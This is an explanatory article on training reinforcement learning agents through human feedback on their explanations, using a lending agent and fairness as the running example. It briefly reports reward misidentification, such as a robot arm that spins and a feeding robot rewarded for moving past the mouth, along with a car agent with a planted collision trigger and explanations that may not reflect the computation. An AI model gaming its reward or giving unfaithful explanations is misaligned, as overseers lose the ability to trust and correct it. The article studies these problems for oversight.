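# Human feedback on an agent's explanations as a way to train it for fairness and other goals its reward omits

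## Judging an agent's reasons as well as its results

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its total score over time. People usually correct an agent through outcome feedback, which means marking a result as good or bad or picking the better of two. Many agents can also explain a decision, for example by listing the inputs with a number for how much each one counted. The person who inspects the explanation, the operator, can object to it even when the decision was right. Training the agent on such objections is rationale feedback. It is most appealing for goals that the score leaves out, such as fairness, because an agent can make an acceptable decision for unacceptable reasons.

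### A lending agent

Lending is a good example, and several research groups have already formulated it as a reinforcement learning problem. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates a lender and a population of loan applicants. Before deciding, the lender observes the *state*, which consists of the newly arrived applicants and each one's financial features, requested loan and demographic group. Its *action* is to approve or deny each applicant. The *reward* is the interest if the borrower repays, the negative of the loan amount if the borrower defaults, and zero if the lender denies the loan. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that results from running a policy, here over repeated rounds of applications and decisions.

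The agent searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum matters because current decisions change future states. In this simulator, a borrower who repays grows richer, and a group that is repeatedly denied loans gradually stops applying. The states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process.

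Ignoring those later effects, on a loan of 10,000 at 10% interest the lender gains 1,000 if the borrower repays and loses 10,000 if the borrower defaults, so approval is profitable on average only when the chance of repayment is above about 91%. The agent needs a good estimate of that chance, but its reward doesn't depend on how it arrives at the estimate.

Suppose the agent learned from records in which income and the wealth of the postcode, put on the same scale, are equal for every applicant. Let its score be w₁ × income + w₂ × postcode wealth. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) then produce the same scores, approvals and profits, so nobody can tell from the results which rule the agent has learned. An explanation that lists the weights would show which one it is, provided the listed weights are the ones the agent actually uses. That is a large assumption and needs its own discussion.

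The difference matters when a well-paid applicant lives in a poor district. An agent that uses the income rule approves the loan, while one that uses the postcode rule denies it. The denial leaves almost no evidence of whether it was wrong, because a lender learns about repayment only from the people it lends to. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly it can distort a common fairness check, which compares how often creditworthy applicants from each group get a loan. If the lender runs that check only on the applicants it approved, the gap between the groups is always zero, since everyone in the sample got a loan.

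### When good results conceal the wrong rule

The lending records are invented, but this kind of failure has occurred in experiments. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward functions for simulated robots from 52,326 pairwise preferences, which a program generated from a known correct reward. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target. The learned reward ranked unseen pairs of trajectories correctly 96.6% of the time. But when the researchers trained an arm to maximise it, the arm folded up and spun. It succeeded in 10% of runs, compared with 82.7% for an arm trained on the correct reward.

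In another of their tasks, a robot fed a patient with a spoon. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth tracked the absolute distance, and the learned reward came to depend on the signed distance. The robot therefore received extra reward for carrying the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Gradient saliency maps, which show how strongly each input raises or lowers the reward, helped the researchers identify the features that the reward wrongly relied on.

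The outcome did eventually reveal the fault, because a spinning arm is hard to miss. Accuracy on fresh data from the same source gave no warning, and a lender has little else to go on before deployment. If the lender then turns away the wrong people, it sees no equally obvious sign of the error. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a simpler case from the video game CoinRun, where the coin always lies to the right and agents can learn "run right" instead of "get the coin". In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) suggested that people who can see the gaps in an agent's understanding of the reward can teach it more efficiently. This is a hypothesis, which they gave as the motive for an experiment they proposed.

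### Three ways to train for what the reward omits

A non-reward objective is a property that people want the agent to have but that its task reward does not measure. The lender's reward, for example, measures money but not whether equally reliable applicants from two groups have the same chance of a loan. The cost c is a number that grows as the agent falls further short of the property.

The most direct way to bring c into training is to subtract it from the reward, so that the agent maximises r − λc. The weight λ sets how much profit the designer will give up to lower c by one unit. Palit and colleagues add a term of this kind to their lender's profit, and setting the weight to zero gives an agent that pursues profit alone. Choosing λ is difficult because the agent can ignore the penalty if λ is small, but may find degenerate ways to avoid it if λ is large. For example, if c is a gap in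 approval rates, the agent can bring it to zero by denying everybody.

Instead of penalising the cost c, a designer can cap it, maximising the expected sum of rewards subject to E[c] ≤ d. Valdrighi and colleagues use a slightly stricter constraint: the gap between the two groups must stay below a small tolerance at every time step. *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (2022) likewise compares a lender that only maximises the bank's cash with lenders under a fairness constraint. Caps are closely related to penalties, since one standard way to enforce a cap is to raise the penalty weight λ while the agent violates the cap and lower it once the agent complies. Palit and colleagues used this method. When their agent had to equalise approval rates among creditworthy applicants, it met the criterion early, the constraint stopped binding,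 and from then on the agent behaved as if it were trained only to maximise profit.

Both methods need somebody to write c down as a formula. Where nobody can, people can compare alternatives, and a preference model fitted to their choices takes the formula's place. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(β·u(A)) / [exp(β·u(A)) + exp(β·u(B))]

A and B are the two alternatives, which may be trajectories, written answers or whole policies, and A ≻ B means that the person prefers A. The score u(A) is the hidden value of A to that person; for a trajectory, it is the sum of the learned rewards along the way. The exponential function, exp, turns any score into a positive number, and the denominator makes the probabilities of the two possible choices add up to one. The coefficient β sets how closely choices follow scores. At β = 0 the person chooses either alternative with equal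 probability, and at a very large β the person almost always picks the one with the higher score. The formula simplifies to σ(β[u(A) − u(B)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training adjusts u to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

In *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the model to whole policies because they see fairness as generally a matter of averages over everything a policy does. In their example, a company's choices give a weight of 0.3 to a loan policy's approval rate and 0.8 to its fairness. If policy A has an approval rate of 0.7 and a fairness score of 0.5, and policy B has 0.5 and 0.8, then u(A) = 0.61 and u(B) = 0.79. The model predicts that the company picks B 54% of the time with β = 1 and 86% of the time with β = 10. Milani and colleagues tested their method on synthetic preferences, with no live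 users. *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* also covers learning from preferences, but it uses "fair" to mean even treatment of several objectives, not of people.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so many reward functions fit the same choices equally well. If an operator compares two batches of loan decisions drawn from records where income and postcode coincide, the income rule and the postcode rule assign each batch the same score, and no number of comparisons can distinguish them. A penalty or a cap computed from those decisions cannot distinguish them either. All three methods can add a fairness goal to training, but if they use only decisions, they do not establish what the agent relies on.

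### Whose explanation, and who judges it

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) divides communication between people and agents into two directions. Agents give people explanations, and people give agents feedback, which in current practice is mostly a choice between two outputs. The subject here is methods that combine the two, in which a person judges an agent's explanation and that judgement changes the agent. In an early version, *Interactive Explanations* (2021), users repaired a bot's behaviour by giving feedback through the bot's own templated explanations.

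Papers often describe two other arrangements in much the same words. In one, the person supplies the reasons. For *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 human comparisons of paired clips of a simulated off-road robot. The annotators tagged each choice with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". A reward model learned to predict the choices and tags together, and the robot then trained on its task reward plus λ times this learned human reward.

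With λ at 0.1, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 66.7% of runs when the model had learned from preferences alone and in 73.3% when it had learned from preferences and tags. Without tags, adding a term that kept the learned reward small and smooth gave 75.0%, and using both gave 78.3%. With λ at 0.2, the smoothing term alone did best, at 81.7% against 73.3% for the combination. The tags therefore helped, but no more than the smoothing term did. The robot in this design also never gives reasons for its actions, so a person has no stated reasons to check. An annotator watching the lending agent could write "approved reliable borrowers" beside a batch of decisions and never learn that the agent had based them on postcode.

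In the remaining arrangement, another model judges the reasons. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain why a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training, had scored one answer above another. To test an explanation, their method adds the behaviour given as the reason to the lower-scoring answer, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and has the reward model score both rewrites. If adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score, the explanation becomes a preferred example in the explainer's next round of training. With the same explainer, the share of reasons that passed both tests rose from 32% to 48% for one reward model and from 38% to 43% for another.

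This usefully checks whether an explanation is true of the system, but not whether the reason is a good one. If a reward model favours long answers, an explanation that cites length would pass. The lending agent's explanation, "postcode", would pass the same check.

Explanations can also guide repairs to a model without anyone judging the explanations. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, trace a language model's bad answers to the training comparisons that probably led to them, then make the model unlearn those comparisons. The feedback in that study is on the answers. The other arrangements are relevant here because they use the same training methods, and they sometimes provide evidence where studies with human critics are scarce.

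### Separate verdicts on the decision and the reason

*Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) gives the clearest general account of human critique. In its framework, the agent presents its behaviour with an explanation, and a critic, who can be a person or an automated function, signals whether each is acceptable. If the critic rejects either, the agent gathers feedback on both and uses it to improve.

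One example is a self-driving car whose training data shows drivers stopping for people crossing with dogs, but never shows a dog alone. Four reward functions fit that data: stop for pedestrians, stop for pedestrians with dogs, stop for pedestrians or dogs, and stop for any object, including plastic bags. The designers intend the third. If the car has learned to stop for pedestrians with dogs, its explanation of its reward in a scene with a person and dogs shows a weight of 0.5 on the combination and only 0.15 on dogs. This tells the critic that the car may not stop for a stray, even though the training data contains no strays. The car then offers the explanation that a rival reward function would give, and the critic picks the better one, so no one needs to film a near miss to correct the car.

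Applied to the lending agent, two verdicts make four combinations:

| Decision | Weights in the explanation | Verdict on decision | Verdict on explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves a high earner from a rich district | income 0.9, postcode 0.1 | accept | accept |
| Approves a high earner from a rich district | income 0.1, postcode 0.9 | accept | reject |
| Denies an applicant just under the cut-off | income 0.9, postcode 0.1 | reject | accept |
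| Denies a high earner from a poor district | income 0.1, postcode 0.9 | reject | reject |

Where the operator accepts both, the agent has passed, at least for that applicant.

Outcome feedback cannot correct an agent that makes the right approval with the wrong weights, because the operator has no complaint about the outcome. If asked about both the decision and the weights, the operator can confirm the approval and move the weight from postcode to income. The agent can satisfy both answers, since the income rule approves this applicant too. Decisions for applicants already on record stay the same, but the agent will now approve a later applicant with a high income from a poor district, whom the postcode rule would have rejected.

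When the operator rejects a denial but accepts its explanation, the weights are probably not the problem. The cut-off, which a list of weights does not include, may be too strict, or the income figure may be wrong. In these cases ordinary outcome feedback is the right tool, and teaching the agent to give income less weight would damage a part that works. A more worrying possibility is that the displayed weights did not produce the denial.

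In the last row, the operator can see that the denial was wrong, but feedback on the outcome alone would leave the agent several ways to comply. For example, it could lower the cut-off for everyone, which would approve this applicant but leave the agent relying on postcode. Rejecting the explanation as well rules out that fix.

This approach is demanding because the operator must know which features ought to count. Mahmud and colleagues assume a critic who can reason about what makes a state good or bad, but who need not foresee every missing scenario. Their evidence covers only part of the framework. It comes from their own reward-learning method, REVEALE, in which rankings of behaviour are supplied beforehand as a fixed dataset and the critic judges only explanations during training. The framework also allows a critic to accept the reason but reject the decision, but REVEALE does not test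 that case.

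## What the agent shows and what the operator can answer

A list of weights is only one way to explain the lending agent, and the kind of explanation limits what feedback an operator can give. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what their methods explain: a single action, a sequence of actions or the whole policy. An operator who sees the explanation of one denial can object to that denial, but needs a view of the whole policy to object to the lending rule.

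### Five kinds of explanation

For example, an agent might approve a loan when the applicant scores at least 0.6. Suppose an applicant has an income of 0.8 and a postcode wealth of 0.3, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With weights of 0.1 on income and 0.9 on postcode wealth, the applicant scores 0.35, so the agent denies the loan.

A feature attribution gives each input a number, here 0.08 for income and 0.27 for postcode. A neural network has no single weight for each input, so methods such as gradients and LIME estimate these numbers. The operator can see that a good income hardly counted. But if postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, the list doesn't show it, because ethnicity has no entry. The list also doesn't show what the agent predicts will happen in later rounds, which is often why a reinforcement learning agent chooses one action over another.

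A counterfactual case is an altered input that would have changed the decision. For this applicant, raising postcode wealth to 0.58 would turn the denial into an approval, but raising income to its maximum would not. Counterfactuals are useful when income and postcode wealth rise and fall together in the records, because the altered applicant doesn't have to resemble anyone in them. A single counterfactual can mislead, though. If income and postcode wealth had equal weights, the same applicant would score 0.55, and raising either postcode wealth to 0.4 or income to 0.9 would be enough for approval. An operator who saw only the postcode counterfactual might conclude that income didn't matter.

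The same idea extends to sequences. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) presents two short trajectories that start in the same state and then diverge, along with the average reward that a learned reward function gives each. In one trajectory, the lender might deny everyone from a poor district for three rounds and average 4, while in the other it approves them and averages 2. The operator could suspect that the reward function penalises lending there. But the trajectories also differ in repayments and in who applies next, so the operator has to guess which difference lowered the reward.

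Wehner and colleagues choose pairs by scoring candidates on six criteria. The two rewards should differ strongly, the trajectories should stay close to each other, and the pair should add something to the pairs already shown. It should also start where the choice of action matters, be plausible and be short. They tested the explanations on a neural network that stood in for a person, with no human participants. After training on 800 pairs from a simulated rescue in a burning building, the network's predictions for new trajectories had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the learned reward. A large difference in reward helped the network most and shortness hardly helped, but Wehner and colleagues caution that people may have other needs because they can follow only a few features at once.

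A readable rule or decision tree describes the whole policy: "if postcode wealth is below 0.5, deny; otherwise, approve if income is at least 0.4". It gives the cut-offs but not the reasons for them, so an operator cannot tell whether 0.5 reflects loan defaults or an accident of the data. The tree may be the policy itself or a simpler copy of an opaque one. Saulières lists 34 works that build such copies, half of them as trees. A copy can agree with the original on most applicants and still differ on the ones an operator cares about.

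Behaviour summaries consist of selected examples of what the agent does. One well-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, selects the moments when the choice of action makes the most difference to the expected return. A lending summary might contain the 20 applications where approval and denial differ most in expected return. The summary shows how the agent behaves but not why, so the operator has to infer the reasons.

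The last kind of explanation is text, such as "denied because of a high risk of default". Anyone can read it, and it can express things that a list of inputs cannot, such as a plan or a doubt. But a program can produce a fluent sentence that has nothing to do with the calculation behind the decision. This problem of faithfulness affects all five kinds to some degree, but it is most obvious with text.

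### Six kinds of answer

The operator's possible answers range from a single click to a written argument.

| Answer | What it tells the learner | What it demands of the operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve or reject the explanation | Whether something is wrong, but not what | A sense of which reasons are acceptable |
| Rank two explanations | Which is closer to the right reasons, even if both are poor | A comparison, without knowing the ideal |
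| Mark a feature as irrelevant | That a change in this feature should not change the decision | Confidence that the feature should never count |
| Supply the correct explanation | The full set of reasons or weights to aim for | A complete view of what should count, and how much |
| Write a rule | The right decision in every case the rule covers | Exact conditions, including the exceptions |
| Comment freely | Potentially any of the above, after interpretation | Only ordinary language, but enough detail to act on |

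Suppose the lending agent uses ten inputs. If the operator rejects its weights, the rejection doesn't show which of the ten to change. Marking postcode as irrelevant sets its weight to zero but leaves the other nine open. Supplying all ten weights would leave none open, but few loan officers could say whether income deserves 0.7 or 0.8, and training would treat a guess the same as a considered judgement.

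Marking a feature as irrelevant doesn't allow for exceptions. A lender may want the agent to ignore postcode in general but consider it for a mortgage on a house that floods. Removing postcode also leaves in inputs that correlate with it, such as the branch where the applicant applied. A written rule can state the exception for floods, but the operator has to think of it in advance.

### Naming what the agent should ignore

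An operator can mark postcode as irrelevant only after noticing that the agent uses it. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) tested how well people notice this. Their agents learned by imitating demonstrations, not by trial and error, but the method could apply to other policies.

In their opening example, a household robot that has only ever seen metal and ceramic mugs crashes while fetching a glass one. The user demonstrates the correct behaviour once. A program then searches for the fewest concepts, such as an object's colour or material, that could be changed in the scene so that every action of the existing policy stays within a small distance of the demonstrated one. If a ceramic mug would have solved the problem, the user sees the failed run beside the successful one and answers whether material should matter. If it shouldn't, the program copies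 the demonstration with every other material and retrains the policy on the copies. For the lender, the program would turn one corrected approval into many that differ only in postcode.

Peng and colleagues first ran a pilot with a simulated robot arm that moves objects on a table. Five people each tried to name the relevant concepts for five tasks without any counterfactuals, and none did better than chance. Two listed too many concepts because they couldn't tell how colour or shape would affect the robot, so they included both to be safe. The other three listed too few. Given the task "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", they named the target's colour but not its shape, because the target in front of them was a pan and they didn't imagine it as anything else. In a bank, a cautious loan officer might make the first mistake by leaving every field in, and one who looks only at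 current applicants might make the second by never thinking of a well-paid person in a poor district.

In the main study, 20 people gave 240 responses across 12 tasks in three simulated environments. They saw the agent fail and named the concept responsible, either from the behaviour alone or with a counterfactual run. Counterfactuals made them significantly more accurate in all three environments (p < 0.001). The gain was largest with the robot arm, where objects could have 29 shapes and 81 colours. The paper describes this as a comparison between separate groups, but according to its procedure, participants saw the counterfactual after giving a first answer. If the same people answered twice, some of the gain may have come from considering the failure a second time.

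Participants also had to decide whether the concept should matter. When the task did depend on it, as in "go to the blue object", they recognized that it mattered 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases they dismissed it, and training on such an answer could teach an agent to ignore something it needs, such as income in a lending decision.

These results are better evidence of how well people diagnose a fault than of how well a complete feedback system would work. A program, not the participants, supplied the demonstrations underlying the counterfactuals. For the retraining experiment, Peng and colleagues had the program vary the right concept as often as participants had identified it, and otherwise choose a concept at random. More accurate feedback produced better policies.

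An agent can also direct people to what they may have overlooked. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot starts with a person's demonstrations. If someone always keeps a coffee cup upright but moves it past a laptop at varying distances, the variation could mean that the distance doesn't matter or that the person wasn't paying attention to it. The robot displays a message that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and the person gives further demonstrations with that in mind. In a study with a physical robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than with no guidance or after watching the robot act.

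The same researchers later replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two trajectories. In Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, the explanation tells people which features to compare, and their user study found that this significantly improved the learned reward. The learner uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a separate coefficient for each feature:

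P(A ≻ B) = σ(Σₗ βₗwₗ[φₗ(A) − φₗ(B)])

Here φₗ(A) is the total of feature l along trajectory A, wₗ is its weight in the reward, and βₗ is how much attention the person gives it. The learner sets βₗ to zero for every feature that the explanation doesn't name. This makes each answer more informative if people consider only the named features. If an operator told to concentrate on postcode still lets income sway the choice, the learner will attribute the effect of income to postcode. The operator in this design also judges only behaviour, using the explanation as a guide, and nobody approves or corrects the explanation itself.

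### Questioning and repairing an agent

In the examples so far, the agent or its designers chose what to show. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people search a library of recorded behaviour for clips that match a query. In pilot studies, people typed queries in their own words, and these were often too vague to search for, such as "The Frog can jump longer". The final version uses menus in which the user describes how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between.

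Amitai and colleagues tested the menus on 40 laypeople and excluded two for finishing suspiciously fast. The participants matched queries about a simulated car to clips or descriptions, with four options per question. They beat chance on all six questions and scored about 90% on four of them. About nine in ten errors came from mixing up "behind" and "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. Such mistakes are more serious in a tool for giving feedback, because the operator would be correcting a situation they hadn't meant to select.

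In a second study, 13 graduate students tried to find a planted fault. A car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to collide with other cars. Eight students could query the agent, while the other five watched a fixed series of clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. Four of the eight identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five.

The students who watched the fixed clips had started better. Four of the five had the right trigger among their early guesses, compared with two of the eight. But three of those four later dropped it for a vaguer answer because they couldn't request the clips that would have tested it. The groups are far too small to settle this, but the pattern suggests that queries help people test guesses more than come up with them.

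A loan officer could use such a tool to find every denied applicant with a high income and a poor postcode. The tool searches only recorded behaviour, so if every high earner in the records had a good postcode, it would find nothing, and the officer would need a counterfactual applicant instead.

None of the students in that study could repair the car. In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi let users both question and repair a bot that plays a clone of the video game *Super Mario Bros.* A user pauses the game and asks why the bot took an action or why it didn't take another. The system replies by filling a template with the action, its danger, the goal it serves and two features of the situation. For a "why didn't" question, the system also looks for a change in the situation that would have led the bot to choose the action the user asked about.

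The user corrects the bot by editing the same template, using menus to choose which features matter, which action to take and which goal to pursue. The program then builds a small practice environment from the chosen features and makes the chosen goal the only reward. The bot begins each attempt with the chosen action, then mixes its old policy with random actions, which become more frequent with every failure. Once the bot has reached the goal three times, the program computes a new policy from the practice runs and inserts it wherever the chosen features apply. The whole repair takes 5 to 30 seconds.

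Thirteen people without expertise in reinforcement learning, most of them from computer science, used the system on a level with three planted faults. Twelve ended up with a bot that could finish the level, and they spent an average of about 25 minutes on the three faults. Eight made every change they wanted. Nine used only "why didn't" questions, which let them compare the bot's choice with the action they thought best.

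Of these studies, this one comes closest to full rationale feedback, because real people edited an explanation and the edit retrained the agent. But no group used the editing menus without the explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed. The displayed features may not be the reasons for the bot's choice, because the system picks the two that occur most often in situations of similar value where the bot takes the same action, and a feature can be common without influencing the choice. Two repairs that cover similar situations but have different goals can also produce unwanted behaviour. In lending, for example, one officer's repair for young applicants could clash with another's for applicants with no credit history.

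Explanations also take time to absorb. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) found that people working with an agent performed somewhat better without explanations than with them, though not significantly (p = 0.136). Those who heard spoken explanations improved fastest but reached the same peak performance. The participants were cooperating with the agent, not correcting it, so the result bears only indirectly on feedback, but it is a reason not to assume that explanations always help.

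### Judging whether the feedback worked

After a correction, the operator needs to know whether the agent has improved. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this with 280 online participants and an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and gave outcome feedback by replacing actions they disagreed with. The program then picked, from a set of ready-made policies, the one that best matched all their corrections so far.

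The participants knew that an update could make the agent worse. Four groups saw different evidence about it:

- 69 people received only a notice that the agent had changed, and the program adopted the new policy automatically.
- 62 people saw the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had given feedback.
- 76 people saw them on a random board.
- 73 people saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

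The last three groups could accept or refuse the update. In the group that had no choice, the new policy was better in 74% of cases on the board that had prompted the feedback, but in only 65% when Solomon and colleagues averaged over 18 boards. So a correction can improve the policy on the board the operator sees and make it worse on others.

People were poor at noticing this harm. When an update made the agent worse overall, those who saw the familiar board chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, so they usually kept the worse agent. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to assume their own feedback has helped. Those who saw the most contrasting board chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The familiar board was better for the narrower task of recognising when an update had improved the agent on that board. People who saw it recognised the improvement in 89.8% of cases,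 compared with 77.7% for those who saw the contrasting board.

Participants' impressions were a bad guide to which display worked. Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups that saw a comparison, and participants rated the familiar board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent.

The contrasting board is harder to provide for a lender, because the program found it using the same scoring formula that defined the better policy. A bank could use profit to find the applicants on whom two policies differ most, but that might hide a difference in fairness. A bank that already had a formula for fairness could use that instead, but would then have less need of an operator. A more modest option would be to show the applicants whom one policy approves and the other denies, which requires no score. Solomon and colleagues did not test that display.

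The other accuracy studies also had a known right answer, because Peng and colleagues assigned the goals and Amitai and colleagues planted the fault. Their results suggest that people diagnose an agent much better when they can see the right contrast, but still make many mistakes. Loan officers would face a harder task, because they may disagree about whether postcode should count at all, and there is no known right answer to settle it. None of these studies measured how often people agree on such a question or had participants rank two explanations.

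## Learning a reward function from accepted and rejected explanations

REVEALE was the 2024 framework's case study. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein designed it in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023) for an agent that doesn't know its reward function. The agent infers one from ranked trajectories, explains it, and revises it when the operator objects. The operator therefore inspects the reward function rather than the policy. In a bank, the explanation would show why the agent assigns a higher reward to approving one applicant than to approving another. The agent would then derive its lending policy from the corrected reward function.

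### From rankings to probabilities

Many reward functions can fit the same rankings, so the program doesn't commit to one at the start. It uses Bayesian inference, which gives each candidate a probability and revises the probabilities as evidence arrives. If R is a reward function and D is the set of ranked trajectories, then

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R)

P(R), the prior, is the probability of R before anyone looks at the rankings. P(D | R), the likelihood, is the probability that a person whose goals match R would have ranked the trajectories this way. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". To get the posterior, the program multiplies each candidate's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

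The likelihood is the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities of all ranked pairs. Mahmud and colleagues took it from *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020). Earlier Bayesian methods calculated how probable a demonstrator's individual actions were under each candidate reward. That required finding the best possible behaviour under the candidate, which can take hours or days for a video game and must be repeated for a great many candidates. With rankings, the program only has to sum each candidate's rewards along the two trajectories and compare the totals. This let Brown and colleagues draw 100,000 samples from a posterior in five minutes on a laptop.

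The program uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample weights because they can take infinitely many values. It starts from some set of weights and repeatedly proposes a small change. It always keeps a change that raises the posterior probability and sometimes keeps one that lowers it. Over a long run, it visits each region of possible weights about in proportion to its posterior probability.

### One round of critique

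After this first inference, REVEALE repeats the following steps:

1. The program finds the reward function with the highest posterior probability.
2. It explains that reward at several test states. The operator chooses them from the training trajectories, or the program picks them at random.
3. The operator approves or rejects each explanation.
4. After a rejection, the operator either supplies the correct explanation or ranks the rejected one against an alternative. The alternative comes from a different reward function, which the program samples from the posterior. If the operator can't choose between the two, the program can offer more.
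5. The program adds the answers to a set C and recalculates the posterior. It stops once the operator has approved the explanation at every test state.

The new posterior has one more factor than the old one:

P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) P(D | R) P(R)

P(C | R) measures how well R fits the operator's answers about explanations.

Mahmud and colleagues tried three kinds of feature attribution. The *gradient* lists how fast the reward rises or falls as each feature increases slightly. *LIME* samples states near the one in question, fits a linear formula to their rewards and lists the formula's weights. They define a *saliency map* as the gradient without its plus and minus signs.

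Suppose the reward for approving an applicant is 0.7 × income − 0.3 × existing debt. The gradient is (0.7, −0.3), and LIME gives the same weights because the reward is linear. The saliency map is (0.7, 0.3), so an operator can see that debt matters but not whether it counts for or against the applicant.

These lists use the reward's gradient, whereas the attributions in the earlier lending example multiplied the weights by the applicant's own values. Because the reward is linear, its gradient is just the weights, so it is exact and the same for every applicant. A neural network's gradient changes from state to state and may misrepresent what drives the output.

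### Answers as constraints

For linear rewards, each answer becomes a constraint. Let X_R(s) be the explanation that reward function R gives at state s, and let dist be a measure of how far apart two explanations are. If the operator supplies the correct explanation X_O(s), the learned reward has to reproduce it:

dist(X_O(s), X_R(s)) = 0

If the operator ranks explanation X₁(s) above X₂(s), the learned reward's own explanation has to be closer to the preferred one:

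dist(X₁(s), X_R(s)) < dist(X₂(s), X_R(s))

P(C | R) is zero for a reward function that breaks any constraint and the same constant for all the others. The remaining reward functions therefore keep their relative probabilities based on the trajectories. This is meant to remove reward functions that fit the training data but would be wrong in new situations.

An approval constrains the reward much more than a ranking does, though it takes less thought, because the program treats an approved explanation as if the operator had supplied it as the correct one. Suppose a loan officer sees weights of 0.9 on income and 0.1 on postcode and approves them as close enough. The first constraint then requires the reward to keep that nine-to-one ratio, so postcode will continue to count even though the officer didn't mean that the weights were exactly right.

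### An illustration with three lending rewards

Suppose a bank's agent considers only three reward functions. The income reward has weights (1, 0) on income and postcode wealth, the postcode reward has (0, 1), and the mixed reward has (0.5, 0.5). Each has a prior probability of one third. As in the earlier lending example, the records can't distinguish between them, so the rankings leave each probability at one third.

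The agent shows the operator the explanations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the operator ranks (1, 0) higher. Only the income reward satisfies the strict constraint, which requires a reward's explanation to be closer to the preferred explanation than to the rejected one. The postcode reward's explanation is closer to the rejected one, and the mixed reward's is equally far from both. The constraint therefore rules out the mixed reward even though the operator never saw its explanation.

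For neural networks, Mahmud and colleagues use a softer rule, in which an answer makes some rewards more probable without ruling any out:

P(X₁ ≻ X₂ | R) = exp(−α·dist(X₁, X_R)) / [exp(−α·dist(X₁, X_R)) + exp(−α·dist(X₂, X_R))]

The coefficient α sets how much weight the program gives each answer. In this example, α = 1 and dist is the straight-line (L2) distance. The income reward's explanation is at distance 0 from the preferred explanation and √2 ≈ 1.41 from the rejected one, so this reward gives the operator's answer a probability of 0.80. For the postcode reward the distances are reversed, and the probability is 0.20. The mixed reward's explanation is 0.71 from each, so the probability is 0.50. Dividing each probability by their sum, 1.5, gives posteriors of about 0.54 for the income reward, 0.13 for the postcode reward and 0.33 for the mixed reward.

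| Answers so far | Income reward | Postcode reward | Mixed reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| (1, 0) above (0, 1) | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| The same answer twice | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| (1, 0) above (0, 1), then (1, 0) above (0.5, 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| (1, 0) above (0, 1), then the reverse | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

One answer might be enough. The income reward is already the most probable, so the agent would explain it in the next round, and the operator would approve. For a second question, a comparison with the mixed explanation would do more to rule out the mixed reward than repeating the first question.

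The last row shows a drawback. If two loan officers disagree, or one officer makes a mistake, the mixed reward becomes the most probable, although neither answer favoured it. If the answers were treated as strict constraints, the two contradictory answers would rule out every reward function.

### Training a neural reward function

Sampling becomes slow when the reward is a neural network with many parameters, so Mahmud and colleagues look for a single good network instead of a distribution. They minimise a loss with two parts:

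L = L_D + λL_E

L_D is the negative log of the Bradley-Terry likelihood, summed over the ranked trajectories, so it is small when the network's rewards agree with the rankings. For rankings of explanations, L_E is the negative log of the soft rule above, summed over the operator's answers. For full corrections, L_E is the sum of the distances between the network's explanations and the correct ones. The coefficient λ sets how much the critiques count relative to the trajectories, and with λ = 0 the agent learns from trajectories alone. When the explanation is a gradient, training the network requires taking the gradient of that gradient, which standard software can do.

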